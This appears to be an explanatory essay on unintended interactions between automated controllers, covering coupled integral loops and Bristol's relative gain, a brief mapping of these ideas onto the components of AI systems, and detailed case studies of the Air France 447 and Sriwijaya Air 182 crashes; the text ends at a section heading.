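# Unintended interactions between automated controls in systems with several components, from aircraft to AI

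## How two stable controllers can make an unstable system

A controller measures something and automatically adjusts something else to keep the measurement near a target. A thermostat holds a room at a chosen temperature, an autopilot holds an aircraft at a chosen height, and software in a data centre moves work away from servers that have stopped responding. A large system can have thousands of controllers. According to the textbook chapter *Interaction*, engineers can often design and tune such a system one controller at a time, because most controllers hardly affect each other.

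A system can fail even when every automatic part in it does what its designers built it to do. Testing each part separately will find nothing wrong, because the cause is an interaction, an effect of two components together that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Process engineers, who run refineries and paper mills, have studied such interactions since at least the 1960s. Their simplest example has only two controllers, and understanding it takes a few preliminary ideas and little more than school algebra.

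### Feedback, stability and integral action

Feedback means that a controller's output changes what the controller measures. For example, when a car on cruise control slows on a hill, the controller detects the lower speed and opens the throttle. The car then speeds up, and the controller detects that too. Engineers call this cycle a loop.

Stability is the tendency of a system to return to its set condition after a disturbance, as a marble at the bottom of a bowl does when pushed. Feedback can make an unstable system stable, but it can also cause instability, as when someone turns a shower tap too far, waits for the hot water, and then turns it too far back. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) gives figures for a simple simulated process whose controller makes a correction proportional to the error. Increasing the controller's gain (the strength of the correction) reduces the error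 that remains after the target changes, but never eliminates it. A gain of 1 leaves half of the change uncorrected, a gain of 2 leaves a third, and a gain of 5 leaves 17%. At a gain of 8, the process becomes unstable.

A controller with integral action closes the gap by adding up all past errors and basing its output on the running total, so it keeps adjusting until the error is zero. On the hill, the total keeps growing while the car is too slow, so the throttle keeps opening and can stop moving only when the speed is back at the target. The controller needs no information about the slope. Åström and Murray point out that the argument holds for any process that settles down, which partly explains why the method is so common. They cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong in which 94.4% of the controllers combined proportional and integral action.

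Because the running total stores past errors, it can keep the controller acting after the error is gone. In another of their simulations, the car meets a six-degree slope, too steep for the engine, five seconds into the run. The throttle soon opens fully, but the error persists and the total keeps growing. When the car regains its target speed at 25 seconds, the total is so large that it keeps the throttle open, an effect engineers call windup. The car overshoots, and its speed settles only at about 40 seconds.

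### Coupling, layers and handover

Coupling is the effect that one controller's adjustment has on what another controller measures. *Multivariable Feedback Control* (Skogestad and Postlethwaite, 2005) gives the example of a soft drink mixed from a stream of sugar and a stream of water. One controller controls the total amount and another controls the sweetness. Adding sugar raises both, while adding water raises the amount and lowers the sweetness, so whichever stream each controller adjusts, correcting its own measurement disturbs the other's.

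Designers often arrange controllers in layers, in which each layer sets the targets for the one below. In a house, a timer sets the thermostat's target temperature for the night, and the thermostat turns the boiler on and off. In the chemical plants that Skogestad and Postlethwaite describe, the top layer plans production over weeks, the layers under it work by the day, the hour and the minute, and the lowest works by the second. Targets pass down through the layers, and reports of trouble in meeting them pass back up. Designers can guard against coupling by making each layer respond at least about five times faster than the one above, so that the settings of one layer have little effect on the stability of the other.

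An automatic control disengages when a person switches it off or it switches itself off. A driver, for example, disengages cruise control by touching the brake. In a handover, one controller, whether a person or a machine, passes a task and its current state to another, as when a nurse briefs the next one at the end of a shift. The hard part is passing on the state. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that operators of manually run plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for the process. Somebody who must take over quickly from an automatic system doesn't have that time and acts on very little information.

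### Two controllers, worked in full

Take a process with two inputs, u1 and u2, and two measurements, y1 and y2. The target for both measurements is zero. The process obeys

y1 = u1 + 2·u2
y2 = 2·u1 + u2

Controller 1 measures y1 and adjusts u1, while controller 2 measures y2 and adjusts u2. Both use pure integral action, meaning that each changes its input at a rate of −k times its measurement, where k is a positive number that sets the speed. For example, if y1 is too high, controller 1 lowers u1.

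Suppose an engineer tests controller 1 alone, with u2 fixed at zero. Then y1 equals u1, so u1 changes at the rate −k·u1 and shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt), which means every disturbance dies away. Controller 2 behaves the same way when tested alone, so the engineer approves both.

With both controllers running, the system is easiest to analyze through the sum and the difference of the two inputs. Adding the two equations gives y1 + y2 = 3·(u1 + u2), so the sum of the inputs changes at −3k times itself and decays quickly. Subtracting them gives y1 − y2 = −(u1 − u2). The minus sign in the process cancels the minus sign in the controllers, so the difference between the inputs changes at +k times itself and grows as e^(kt). The numbers 3 and −1 are the eigenvalues of the coupling matrix, the table of coefficients with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies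 a particular combination of inputs without otherwise changing it. Under these controllers, a combination decays if its eigenvalue is positive and grows if it is negative. Any disturbance that does not affect both inputs equally contains some of the growing combination, so in practice the error always grows out of control.

The physical reason appears if one imagines that controller 2 does its job perfectly and holds y2 at zero. Then 2·u1 + u2 = 0, so u2 = −2·u1. Putting that into the first equation gives

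y1 = u1 + 2·(−2·u1) = −3·u1

When controller 1 worked alone, raising u1 by one unit raised y1 by one. With both controllers running, the same change also raises y2, so controller 2 lowers u2 by two units, which lowers y1 by four. The net effect on y1 is −3. Controller 1 still lowers u1 whenever y1 is too high, as it correctly did in the test, but this now raises y1 further.

Slowing both controllers by reducing k makes the error grow more slowly but does not stop it. Giving the controllers different speeds does not help either, because one growing combination remains for any pair of positive speeds. Speeding up controller 2 makes the error grow faster, with the growth rate rising from k towards 3k as the controller approaches perfect control of y2.

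If the coupling is weakened from 2 to 0.5, then y1 = u1 + 0.5·u2 and y2 = 0.5·u1 + u2. The eigenvalues become 1.5 and 0.5. Both are positive, so every disturbance dies away. If controller 2 holds y2 at zero, then u2 = −0.5·u1 and y1 = 0.75·u1. Controller 1 loses a quarter of its effect but still moves y1 in the right direction. The table shows both versions starting from u1 = 1 and u2 = 0, with time in units of 1/k.

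| Time | y1, coupling 2 | y2, coupling 2 | y1, coupling 0.5 | y2, coupling 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.28 | 1.43 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −10.0 | 10.0 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| 5 | −74.2 | 74.2 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

A short test could easily miss the instability in the strongly coupled system. After one unit of time, the system does not look alarming, and y2 has even fallen.

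The boundary between the two behaviours is a coupling of exactly 1, where y1 and y2 are the same quantity and no controller could set them separately. Skogestad and Postlethwaite analyse a less symmetrical system, in which u1 affects y2 with strength 5 and u2 affects y1 with a strength that they vary. Their two integral controllers are each stable alone, but the pair becomes unstable once the varied strength passes 0.2, where the product of the two cross effects exceeds the product of the two direct effects. Just below that point, at 0.17, the system is stable but the controllers largely cancel each other's effects. When the varied strength is −1, the interaction instead multiplies the effective strength of each loop by about six, and the measurements oscillate before they settle. Strong coupling therefore does not always cause instability, because its effect depends on its sign as well as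 its size.

### Bristol's relative gain

In 1966 Bristol proposed a number, the relative gain, to detect this kind of trouble in advance. It is the effect of an input on its own measurement while all other controllers are off, divided by the same effect while the other controllers hold their measurements exactly at target. For controller 1 in the example, the two effects are 1 and −3, so the relative gain is −1/3. With two controllers, the relative gain also equals 1/(1 − p), where p is the product of the cross effects divided by the product of the direct effects. This gives 1/(1 − 4) = −1/3 for the example and 1/(1 − 0.25) = 4/3 with the coupling at 0.5.

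A relative gain of 1 means that the other controllers make no difference to the loop once the system settles. Above 1 they weaken the loop, between 0 and 1 they strengthen it, and a negative value means that they reverse its effect. Cesar de Prada explains in lecture slides that loops interact when the gain of one changes as another is switched between automatic and manual.

Bristol's measure began as a rule of thumb, and Grosdidier (1986) was among those who later tied it rigorously to stability. The main result, as Skogestad and Postlethwaite state it, concerns a stable process with integral action in every controller. If one controller has a negative relative gain in the settled state, at least one of the following is true:

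- the system as a whole is unstable;
- that controller is unstable when it runs by itself;
- the system becomes unstable when that controller stops.

Engineers soon notice when a system is unstable as a whole, but the other possibilities can stay hidden for years, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose that controller 2 is already running, and fast, when an engineer sets up controller 1. The engineer nudges u1 upwards, sees y1 go down, and sensibly builds controller 1 with its sign reversed, so that it raises u1 when y1 is too high. As long as controller 2 is the faster of the two, the pair is stable and will pass any modest test with both running. If somebody then switches controller 2 off, y1 immediately equals u1 again. Controller 1 now pushes the wrong way and y1 grows exponentially, even though nobody has changed controller 1. Skogestad and Postlethwaite add that the same thing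 happens when a valve reaches the end of its travel, because that takes its controller out of service.

Changing which input each controller adjusts often fixes the problem. If u1 controls y2 and u2 controls y1, the relative gain in the example is 4/3, the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, and the system is stable. In the soft-drink plant, where the recipe is one fifth sugar, the relative gain is 0.2 if the sugar stream controls the total amount and 0.8 if the water stream does, so the water stream is the better choice.

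In the simple form used here, the relative gain describes only settled conditions, and Skogestad and Postlethwaite argue that its value at the speeds where the loops work usually matters more. The chapter *Interaction* describes a system with a relative gain of exactly 1, which appears ideal. Two fast controllers work very well together on it, but the system becomes unstable if one of the loops breaks. Calculating the relative gain also requires knowing all the gains, including those between loops.

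### Switching one controller off

In the original pair, with a coupling of 2, an operator might notice the runaway at time 3 and switch controller 2 off. At that moment u1 is about 10, u2 is about −10, y1 is about −10 and y2 is about 10.

The system is stable again immediately. Controller 1 now runs alone, as it did in its test, and brings y1 smoothly to zero. But u2 stays at −10, where controller 2 left it. To cancel the effect of u2 on y1, controller 1 has to raise u1 to 20, so y2 settles at 2·20 − 10 = 30. This is three times as far from its target as when the operator stepped in, and y2 will stay there until somebody changes u2. An operator who watches only y1 will not notice the error, because y1 is steady at its target.

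Whoever takes over u2, person or machine, therefore also takes over the −10. The same problem arises when a controller is switched back on. If it kept adding up errors while it was disconnected and couldn't correct them, its running total will be far from any useful value, and the process will jolt. Åström and Murray describe the standard precaution, an extra feedback path that keeps adjusting the running total during manual control so that the controller's output follows the manual setting. The output then doesn't jump when the person switches back to automatic. The designer has to add this path deliberately, because neither controller needs it for its ordinary work.

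### Instability, lost stability and masked faults

Real failures do not all look like the runaway in the table. When a system is unstable in the strict sense, any small disturbance starts an error that keeps growing on its own. This growth usually appears in the measurements before long, though perhaps not soon enough.

A system can also lose a stabilising property without disturbances starting to grow. A tank with a steady inflow and an open outlet at the bottom is stable without a controller. If the level rises, the pressure at the outlet rises, more water leaves, and the level comes back down. If a controller is added to hold the outflow constant, perhaps because a machine downstream needs a steady supply, the level no longer corrects itself. It may stay normal for weeks while inflow and outflow happen to match, but a slight mismatch will slowly fill or empty the tank. Aircraft similarly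 tend to return to a set speed, and automatic trim can remove that tendency. An operator may have years of experience with a system that corrected itself, and no instrument that shows it has stopped doing so.

Masking occurs when an automatic system compensates for a real fault and so keeps anyone from noticing it. Compensation is an automatic adjustment that offsets a fault or disturbance, so that the controlled quantity looks normal. For example, a car with a dragging brake will hold its speed under cruise control because the controller opens the throttle to make up for the drag. A better controller leaves less evidence of the fault. With integral action, the speed error is zero, and the only evidence is the throttle position, which the driver has no reason to watch. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until the trend is beyond control. She recommended that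 automatic equipment monitor its own variables for unusual movement and fail obviously. The driver will probably discover the bad brake when the throttle reaches its limit, or when the car slows much harder than it should after the driver switches off cruise control. In the second case, switching it off will seem to have caused the fault, although the fault was already there.

### The parts of an AI system

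A modern AI product is also a system of several components, some of which adjust themselves or each other. Its central component is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that takes in text and produces more. Developers shape the model's behaviour in training, partly with reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. A model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, is called an agent.

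The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and manages its input. A router selects which model or group of servers handles each request. The memory holds the text the system keeps from one step to the next, including the agent's working record of instructions, actions and results. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so many harnesses replace a long record with a shorter summary, which is called context compaction. A monitor watches the other components and can issue a warning, block an action or disconnect a component.

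Some of these parts are controllers in the strict sense. Compaction, for instance, measures the length of a record and shortens the record to keep it under a limit. The parts are also coupled, since the summary changes what the model reads, and what the model writes changes what the monitor has to judge. But nobody can write a table of coefficients for how much one component's adjustment changes another's measurement, and the quantities are often not numbers.

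Shaw (2025), in *Design Obligations for Software, with Examples from Data Abstraction and Adaptive Systems*, argues that classical feedback theory offers complete analysis and guarantees only where the relations are simple, which they are not in modern adaptive software. She still wants designers to show that the target is reachable, that control actions move the system towards it, and that the system stays stable under outside disturbances. Where the size of an effect is unknown, a designer may at least be able to establish its sign. Controller 1, tested alone, would have met her requirement that control actions move the system towards the target, but it failed as soon as controller 2 came on. Designers therefore also have to say which other parts were running when they showed that a controller met these requirements.

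## Air France 447: automatic trim and the loss of speed stability

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled near 38,000 feet and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its engines and control surfaces responded to the pilots' inputs throughout. France's air safety investigators, the BEA, could reconstruct the flight in detail only after search teams raised the recorders from the seabed in May 2011.

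The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) is mostly about the crew, their training and the cockpit displays, but about a page covers an aircraft's natural tendency to return to a set speed. The A330's control system removes this tendency and normally provides a substitute. On this flight, the system stopped providing the substitute but did not restore the natural tendency.

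### How a conventional aircraft holds its speed

The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. Lift grows roughly in proportion to this angle and to the square of the airspeed. Lift must equal weight in level flight, so an aircraft that loses a tenth of its speed needs an angle of attack about 23% larger to stay level (1/0.9² ≈ 1.23). Above a critical angle, the air no longer follows the upper surface of the wing, lift drops, and the aircraft stalls.

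An airliner has a small horizontal wing at its tail, called the stabiliser, with a hinged flap called the elevator along its rear edge. The pilot raises or lowers the nose with the elevator. To hold a new speed without constantly pushing or pulling on the controls, the pilot trims the aircraft, which on large jets means tilting the whole stabiliser slightly. Each trim setting balances the aircraft at one angle of attack and so, in level flight, at one speed.

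Positive longitudinal static stability is the tendency to return to that balance. Let α be the angle of attack and α₀ the angle at which the trim balances the aircraft. Near the balance, the turning effect on the nose is

M = −c·(α − α₀)

where c is a positive number and a positive M raises the nose. Suppose the engines deliver slightly too little thrust and the aircraft slows. Lift drops below weight, the aircraft begins to sink, and the air now meets the wing from further below. This pushes α above α₀, so M becomes negative and the nose goes down. The aircraft descends and regains speed without any action by the pilot. Like the tank with an open outlet, it corrects itself with no controller at all.

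A pilot who wants to stay level at the lower speed has to pull the stick back to cancel M, and pull it back more as the aircraft slows. As the BEA points out, the position of the stick therefore gives the pilot a sense of how the speed compares with the trimmed speed, and the approach to a stall in a conventional aircraft always involves some nose-up input.

### Load-factor control and automatic trim

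On the A330, computers convert sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces, following a set of rules called a control law. Moving the stick forwards or backwards commands a load factor rather than an elevator angle. The load factor is the ratio of lift to weight, which is 1 in level flight and higher when the aircraft pulls up. When the pilot releases the stick, the computers hold the load factor close to 1, so the aircraft keeps to its path.

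Suppose again that thrust is slightly too low, this time with nobody touching the stick:

1. The aircraft slows, and the load factor starts to fall below 1.
2. The computers move the elevator to raise the nose, and the angle of attack grows until lift equals weight again.
3. Automatic trim turns the stabiliser in the nose-up direction, which lets the elevator return towards the middle of its range.
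4. The aircraft is now in balance at a lower speed, on the same path, with the stick still centred.

The control system has moved α₀ along with α, so M in the equation stays at zero at any speed. Engineers call this neutral static stability. It makes the aircraft easy to fly, because the pilot can set a path and let go of the stick. But the pilot no longer feels a loss of speed through the stick and has to read it from the instruments.

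The speed now depends only on the balance between thrust and drag. Normally another controller, the autothrust, controls it by adjusting the engines. If the autothrust is off and the thrust is too low, nothing in the basic pitch control stops the aircraft from slowing. Below the speed of least drag, slowing down increases drag, which slows the aircraft further. The BEA notes that an A330 flying without its protections and with too little thrust for its flight path would eventually stall "without any inputs on the sidestick".

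### Why the authorities accepted neutral stability

In its normal control law, the A330 also has flight-envelope protection, a set of automatic limits that keep the aircraft within a safe range of speeds, attitudes and angles of attack. One of these limits keeps the angle of attack below the stall, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. If the engines cannot sustain level flight at the permitted angle, the aircraft descends.

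The BEA writes in section 2.2.5 of its report that neutral stability might seem to conflict with some of the basic regulations, but that the certification authorities accepted it on the basis of special conditions and interpretation material. It explains that flight-envelope protections such as this one make neutral stability acceptable.

This trade-off is reasonable because a drift towards low speed does not matter much if it cannot end in a stall. A conventional aircraft gently resists every departure from its trimmed speed, but a determined pilot can still pull it into a stall. The A330 does not resist such departures in the middle of its speed range, but it has a firm limit at the edge.

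The argument for accepting neutral stability holds only while the protection against high angles of attack works. That protection needs airspeed measurements that the computers accept as valid, but load-factor control and automatic trim can continue without them. A single failure can therefore disable the protection while leaving the aircraft neutrally stable.

Airbus had provided a stall warning for when the protection is lost, with a synthetic voice calling "stall" and a cricket sound. Preventing a stall then depended on this warning and on the crew acting on it.

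### Ice in the speed probes

An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that capture the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three. Its flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds and discard any value that strays too far from the other two. This works well against a single faulty probe, but ice crystals at high altitude can block all three at about the same time. The blockage usually clears by itself within a minute or two.

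Shortly after 2:00 UTC, the captain of flight 447 left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots took over at 35,000 feet. At 2:10:05, as the first speed readings dropped sharply, the autopilot disengaged. The flight-control computers switched from the normal control law to one called alternate 2B, and within seconds the autothrust disengaged as well. The speed on the left display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby speed for 54 seconds, and the speed on the right display, in front of the copilot at the controls, for at most 61 seconds.

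In alternate 2B, the aircraft has no protection against high or low speed, and the displays no longer show the limit speeds. In pitch, the stick still commands a load factor and automatic trim still runs, so the aircraft handles almost as before and the pilot cannot feel through the stick that the protection is gone. Roll control does change, because the stick now moves the roll surfaces directly.

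The A330 has another control law, for abnormal attitudes, in which automatic trim stops. The same loss of speed data made this law harder to activate. The BEA found that because the flight-control computers had rejected all three sources of air data, only inertial measurements, such as an extreme bank angle, could have activated it. The aircraft never met those conditions, so automatic trim stayed on.

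Shortly before the autothrust disengaged, the crew had lowered the target speed from Mach 0.82 to about 0.80, so the autothrust had reduced thrust to let the aircraft slow. When it disengaged, it locked the thrust at that setting. The engine fans were turning at 84% of their reference speed, and level flight needed 95%. Like the operator who switches off a controller and inherits its last output, the copilots took over a setting that was meant to be temporary. They released the lock at 2:10:23, when the aircraft was already climbing steeply.

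### From cruise to stall

A gust rolled the aircraft to the right just as the autopilot disengaged. The copilot at the controls responded with large sideways movements of the stick and pulled it back, raising the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. He may have pulled back because his altimeter reading had dropped by about 330 feet. The A330 uses the measured speed to correct its altitude reading, so the blocked probes made the aircraft appear to have descended. The BEA thinks surprise and a wish to regain the cruising altitude can explain the first pull, but it found no certain explanation for why he kept pulling.

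The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. At that height and speed, an airliner that gains 3,000 feet without extra thrust loses about a sixth of its speed, because the climb uses up kinetic energy. In cruise at Mach 0.8, only about 1.5 degrees of angle of attack, or roughly 40 knots, separate normal flight from the stall warning.

The other pilot noticed the climb and told the pilot flying several times to go down. He lowered the nose somewhat, but never enough to stop the climb. When the stall warning began to sound continuously at 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the autopilot disengaged, he selected full thrust and kept pulling back on the stick.

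Over the next minute or so, the stabiliser moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed until the end of the flight. In its summary of the investigation, the Flight Safety Foundation attributes this to automatic trim responding to the continued back pressure on the stick. It describes the final position as fully nose-up, while the BEA gives only the angle. The trim system did not malfunction. When the investigators fed the recorded stick movements into a simulation of the flight-control computers, it produced elevator and stabiliser positions consistent with the recorded ones.

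The table compares the state of the aircraft with what two of its automatic systems were presenting to the crew. The flight director is a pair of bars on each pilot's main display that show which way to steer to follow a selected path.

| Time (UTC) | Aircraft | Flight-director bars | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:08–2:10:17 | Nose rising, climb beginning | Gone | Two bursts of under a second |
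| 2:10:26–2:10:36 | Climbing fast | Back, with a target climb of 6,000 ft/min | Silent |
| 2:10:51 | About 37,500 ft, angle of attack about 6° | Back since 2:10:47, target climb 1,400 ft/min | Starts, then sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 2:11:45 | About 35,000 ft, falling at 10,000 ft/min, angle of attack above 40° | Gone | Stops |
| 2:12:52–2:12:57 | Still stalled and falling | Back, target climb 1,400 ft/min | Sounds again while the copilot pulls |
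| 2:14:28 | End of the recording | Gone | – |

### Flight directors that came back by themselves

After the autopilot and autothrust disengage, a pilot has to press a button to switch them on again. The flight directors, however, stay engaged when too few speed readings are valid. Their bars disappear, then return automatically once two sources of air data have been valid again for about a second. On flight 447 the bars disappeared and returned several times.

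The flight directors also came back in a different mode. Before the failure they had guided the pilots to hold the cruising altitude. From 2:10:26 they guided them to climb at 6,000 feet per minute, which was about the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing. The copilot's pull on the stick had in effect set the target that the display then guided him to follow. Only a small line of text at the top of the display showed the change of mode, and neither copilot called it out.

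He may have followed the bars. His inputs fit them for part of the time, and the BEA considers it likely that they influenced him. During the stall warning, they could have prompted him to hold the nose at about 12.5 degrees when he needed to lower it. The bars had vanished and then returned, which may have made them more convincing, since a pilot could reasonably conclude that the data were good again. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching the flight directors off, but neither copilot called for that procedure.

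### A stall warning that stopped in the stall

The stall warning's threshold depended on the failed speed measurement. It varies with the Mach number, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle of attack at high speed. When all three speed readings were far too low, the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle of attack. This probably cut short the first warnings, which should have lasted until about 2:10:15 and then sounded again at 2:10:17. The crew heard only two fragments, and one pilot asked what they were.

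The other dependence appeared once the aircraft was deep in the stall. Angle-of-attack sensors are small vanes that need enough airflow to give a usable reading. To prevent false alarms, the computers treat the vanes' readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, and without a valid angle the stall warning cannot sound. By about 2:11:45 the stall had brought the measured speeds below that limit, and the warning stopped just after the captain had come back into the cockpit.

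From then on, the warning responded to the stick in the wrong direction. When the copilot lowered the nose, the angle of attack fell a little, the readings became valid and the warning started. When he raised the nose, which was the wrong thing to do, the readings became invalid and the warning stopped. He appears to have responded to the returning warning with a nose-up input at least twice. This is the same change of sign as in the example with two controllers, except that here a person was in the loop.

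The plane had been stalled for almost a minute when the 60-knot rule first silenced the alarm, so the rule didn't cause the stall. The BEA judged that it was doubtless too late to recover by then, although the intermittent warning must have made the captain's task harder. More troubling, the alarm had sounded continuously for 54 seconds before the rule first silenced it, and neither copilot had mentioned it.

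### How much the missing stability mattered

The BEA says only that the absence of positive static stability "could have contributed" to the pilot's failure to identify the approaching stall. Its list of causes and contributing factors includes the inappropriate control inputs, the lack of training in manual flying and in handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude, the poor display of the speed disagreement, and the difficulty of understanding a control law without angle-of-attack protection. The list does not include the missing stability or the position of the stabiliser.

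The flight data support this caution. The stabiliser was still at about 3 degrees when the continuous stall warning began, so its later movement cannot have brought the aircraft to that point. A BEA simulation of the 54 seconds after 2:10:00 showed that without the copilot's inputs the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. The aircraft stalled because a pilot made it climb until it had too little speed, although neutral stability could have let it drift into a stall over a longer time if nobody had restored the thrust.

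Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control. The BEA studied thirteen earlier events on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. In most of them, the autopilot disconnected and the control law changed to alternate, as on flight 447. The pilots held a cruise attitude or descended. The closest parallel is a November 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM, which the investigators considered separately. Both pilots of that A330 pulled back when the autopilot disengaged, one as far as the stick would go, and the stall warning sounded several times. They responded to the warning by pushing the stick hard forward, and the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude. Evidently crews can keep control without natural speed stability if they believe the stall warning.

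Still, there are reasons to think that speed stability would have helped. In a conventional aircraft trimmed for cruise, the copilot would have had to pull harder and harder as the speed fell, and letting go would have lowered the nose. On flight 447, a centred stick did not have that effect. The BEA writes that after the aircraft left its flight envelope, holding the stick in a nose-up or neutral position made the situation worse and recovery uncertain or even impossible. By then the automatic trim had also moved the stabiliser far towards nose-up, which opposed the nose-down movement needed for recovery. The copilot did not respond to a voice calling "stall" or to strong vibration, so it is impossible to know whether he would have responded to a growing force on the stick.

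The protection may also have affected the crew. The copilot at the controls may not have grasped what the change to alternate law meant, although his colleague had read it out. The BEA suggests he may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, which was true of the A330 in normal law. If so, he would have thought the alarm was false, and he could have taken the vibration and the noise of the air as signs of excessive speed. At one point he said he had the impression they "have speed", and he set the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

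The copilots had practised the approach to a stall only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and already knew the correct response. They had not practised flying by hand at cruising altitude. The BEA reviewed reports from seventeen similar incidents and found that crews rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure and that many regarded the stall warning as inconsistent with their situation. The copilots' initial disbelief was therefore fairly ordinary.

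The flight-control computers had a check designed to detect the blockage of several probes, and it worked. The copilots realised within about eleven seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings. But the cockpit messages listed only the consequences, such as the disengaged autopilot and the lost protections, and not the disagreement between the measured speeds. The authorities had known about the neutral stability since certification, but nobody had established that ordinary crews would recognise its consequences once the protection was gone. To address this, the BEA recommended training in all the A330's control laws, including at the limits of the flight envelope.

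### The rule against early re-engagement

In December 2010 the European Aviation Safety Agency issued a directive about a related danger. It told crews who lost airspeed readings not to re-engage the autopilot until the readings had been consistent again for 30 seconds. The agency warned that re-engaging it sooner could cause the aircraft to pitch up or down out of control.

The danger arises because the computers check the speed readings partly by comparing them, and two blocked probes can give similar readings that are both far too low. An autopilot relying on these readings would move the control surfaces as if the aircraft were flying much more slowly than it was. The BEA observed that, in earlier incidents, the reappearance of the flight directors could prompt a crew to engage the autopilot at such a moment.

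This did not happen on flight 447. According to the BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447 on 1st June 2009* (2011), an update published soon after the recorders were recovered, the autopilot and autothrust stayed off for the rest of the flight. The agency had issued its directive five months before anyone could read those recorders. Under the directive, crews had to wait 30 seconds before re-engaging the autopilot, but the flight directors, which relied on the same speeds, could return after one second. In its final report, the BEA asked the agency to have the flight directors' logic reviewed too, including whether they should stay off until a pilot switched them back on.

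## Sriwijaya Air 182: an autopilot that hid uneven thrust

On 9 January 2021, Sriwijaya Air flight 182, a Boeing 737-500, crashed into the Java Sea less than five minutes after leaving Jakarta for Pontianak, killing all 62 people on board. One of its two thrust levers had stuck. The automatic system that sets engine power compensated by reducing the other engine's power, and the autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust. For about a minute, the flight looked normal while the difference in thrust between the engines grew.

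The automatic systems on flight 182 masked a mechanical fault until the autopilot reached its limit and disengaged, whereas automatic trim on Air France 447 had removed a natural tendency of the aircraft. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, published their final report in November 2022. AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021* reproduces long extracts from it.

### One stuck lever

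The 737's autothrottle physically moves the thrust levers, so the pilots can see what it is doing. At 07:38:35 UTC, as the aircraft climbed through about 7,800 feet, the autopilot switched to holding a selected rate of climb, and the autothrottle switched from holding climb power to holding a selected speed. The new settings needed less power. Five seconds later, the left lever began to move back. The right lever stayed at about 46 degrees, and the right engine's fan kept turning at 91.8% of its reference speed.

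The autothrottle was now correcting the aircraft's speed, which depends on the combined thrust of both engines. Because the right engine was still at climb power, the autothrottle could reach the target speed only by reducing the left engine's thrust further. The speed settled at about 238 knots, close to the 240 that KNKT thinks the crew had selected, and stayed there until the autopilot disengaged.

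KNKT attributed the stuck lever to friction or binding in the mechanical linkage, but did not find exactly where. The linkage includes a torque switch, which stops the autothrottle from driving a lever that resists, so that a pilot can override the autothrottle by hand. Friction in the cable can also open the switch, and the lever then stays where it is until the friction eases. KNKT ruled out a fault in the switch mechanism.

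### What the autopilot was holding

Uneven thrust turns an aircraft's nose towards the weaker engine. The wing on the other side then moves faster through the air and produces more lift, so the aircraft also rolls towards the weaker engine. Let D be the amount by which the right engine's thrust exceeds the left engine's, and let w be the angle by which the autopilot turns the control wheel to the right. In simplified form, the tendency to roll left is

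R = k·D − a·w

where k and a are positive numbers. To hold a steady bank, the autopilot adjusts w until R is zero, which gives w = (k/a)·D. The bank angle then contains no information about the engines, while the wheel angle is a direct measure of the thrust difference. The crew had selected a right turn, and as long as the autopilot could keep R at zero, they got one.

This balance can end in two ways. If w reaches the autopilot's limit while D is still growing, the aircraft starts to roll slowly. If the autopilot disconnects, w drops to zero and the whole of k·D acts at once. Both happened on flight 182, 25 seconds apart.

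The figures in the table come from KNKT's findings, some as reported in the accident summary *B735, en-route, north northwest of Jakarta Indonesia, 2021* and Aviacionline's *Final report on Sriwijaya Air crash blames crew and autothrottle system* (2022). The right engine stayed at 91.8% throughout.

| Time (UTC) | Left engine | Bank | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:38:40 | 92.3%, starting to fall | 20° right | Left lever starts to move back |
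| 07:39:19 | 81.5% | 15° right | Aircraft at 9,800 ft, turning as selected |
| 07:39:40 | 67.5% | 15° right | Control wheel 19° to the right |
| 07:39:48 | 59.3% | Level | Right turn stops 29° short of the selected heading |
| 07:39:54 | About 49% | 7° left | First officer calls "set standard", a routine altimeter check |
| 07:40:05 | 35.1% | 37° left | Warning of excessive bank; autopilot disengages at about 10,700 ft |
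| 07:40:10 | About 34% | More than 45° left | Autothrottle disengages, nose more than 10° down |

At 07:39:40 the right aileron, the hinged surface that controls roll on that wing, was up 5.8 degrees. KNKT says the autopilot's command reaches its limit at 5.75 degrees, so the autopilot apparently couldn't move the aileron any further. The left engine kept slowing, and within eight seconds the plane was no longer banked to the right.

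When the bank warning sounded, the captain briefly pressed the stabiliser trim switch, which disconnects the autopilot, and the wheel returned to the centre. He then turned the wheel left, by up to 18 degrees over four seconds, and the left bank grew to about 49 degrees. KNKT thinks he may have believed that the aircraft was rolling too far right, because he had selected a right turn and the wheel had been well over to the right for at least 25 seconds. If KNKT is correct, the captain took the wheel's position as a sign that the aircraft was banking right, when the autopilot had turned the wheel that way to correct a roll to the left.

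The captain reversed the wheel within seconds, but the left engine was now near idle and the right one was still at climb power. After the autothrottle disengaged, nobody moved the thrust levers for nine seconds. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing avionics engineer, argues in Satcom Guru's *SJ182 A Sequence to Tragedy* (2022) that the uneven thrust kept the captain from rolling level. The flight recording stopped at 07:40:28.

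### The cruise thrust split monitor

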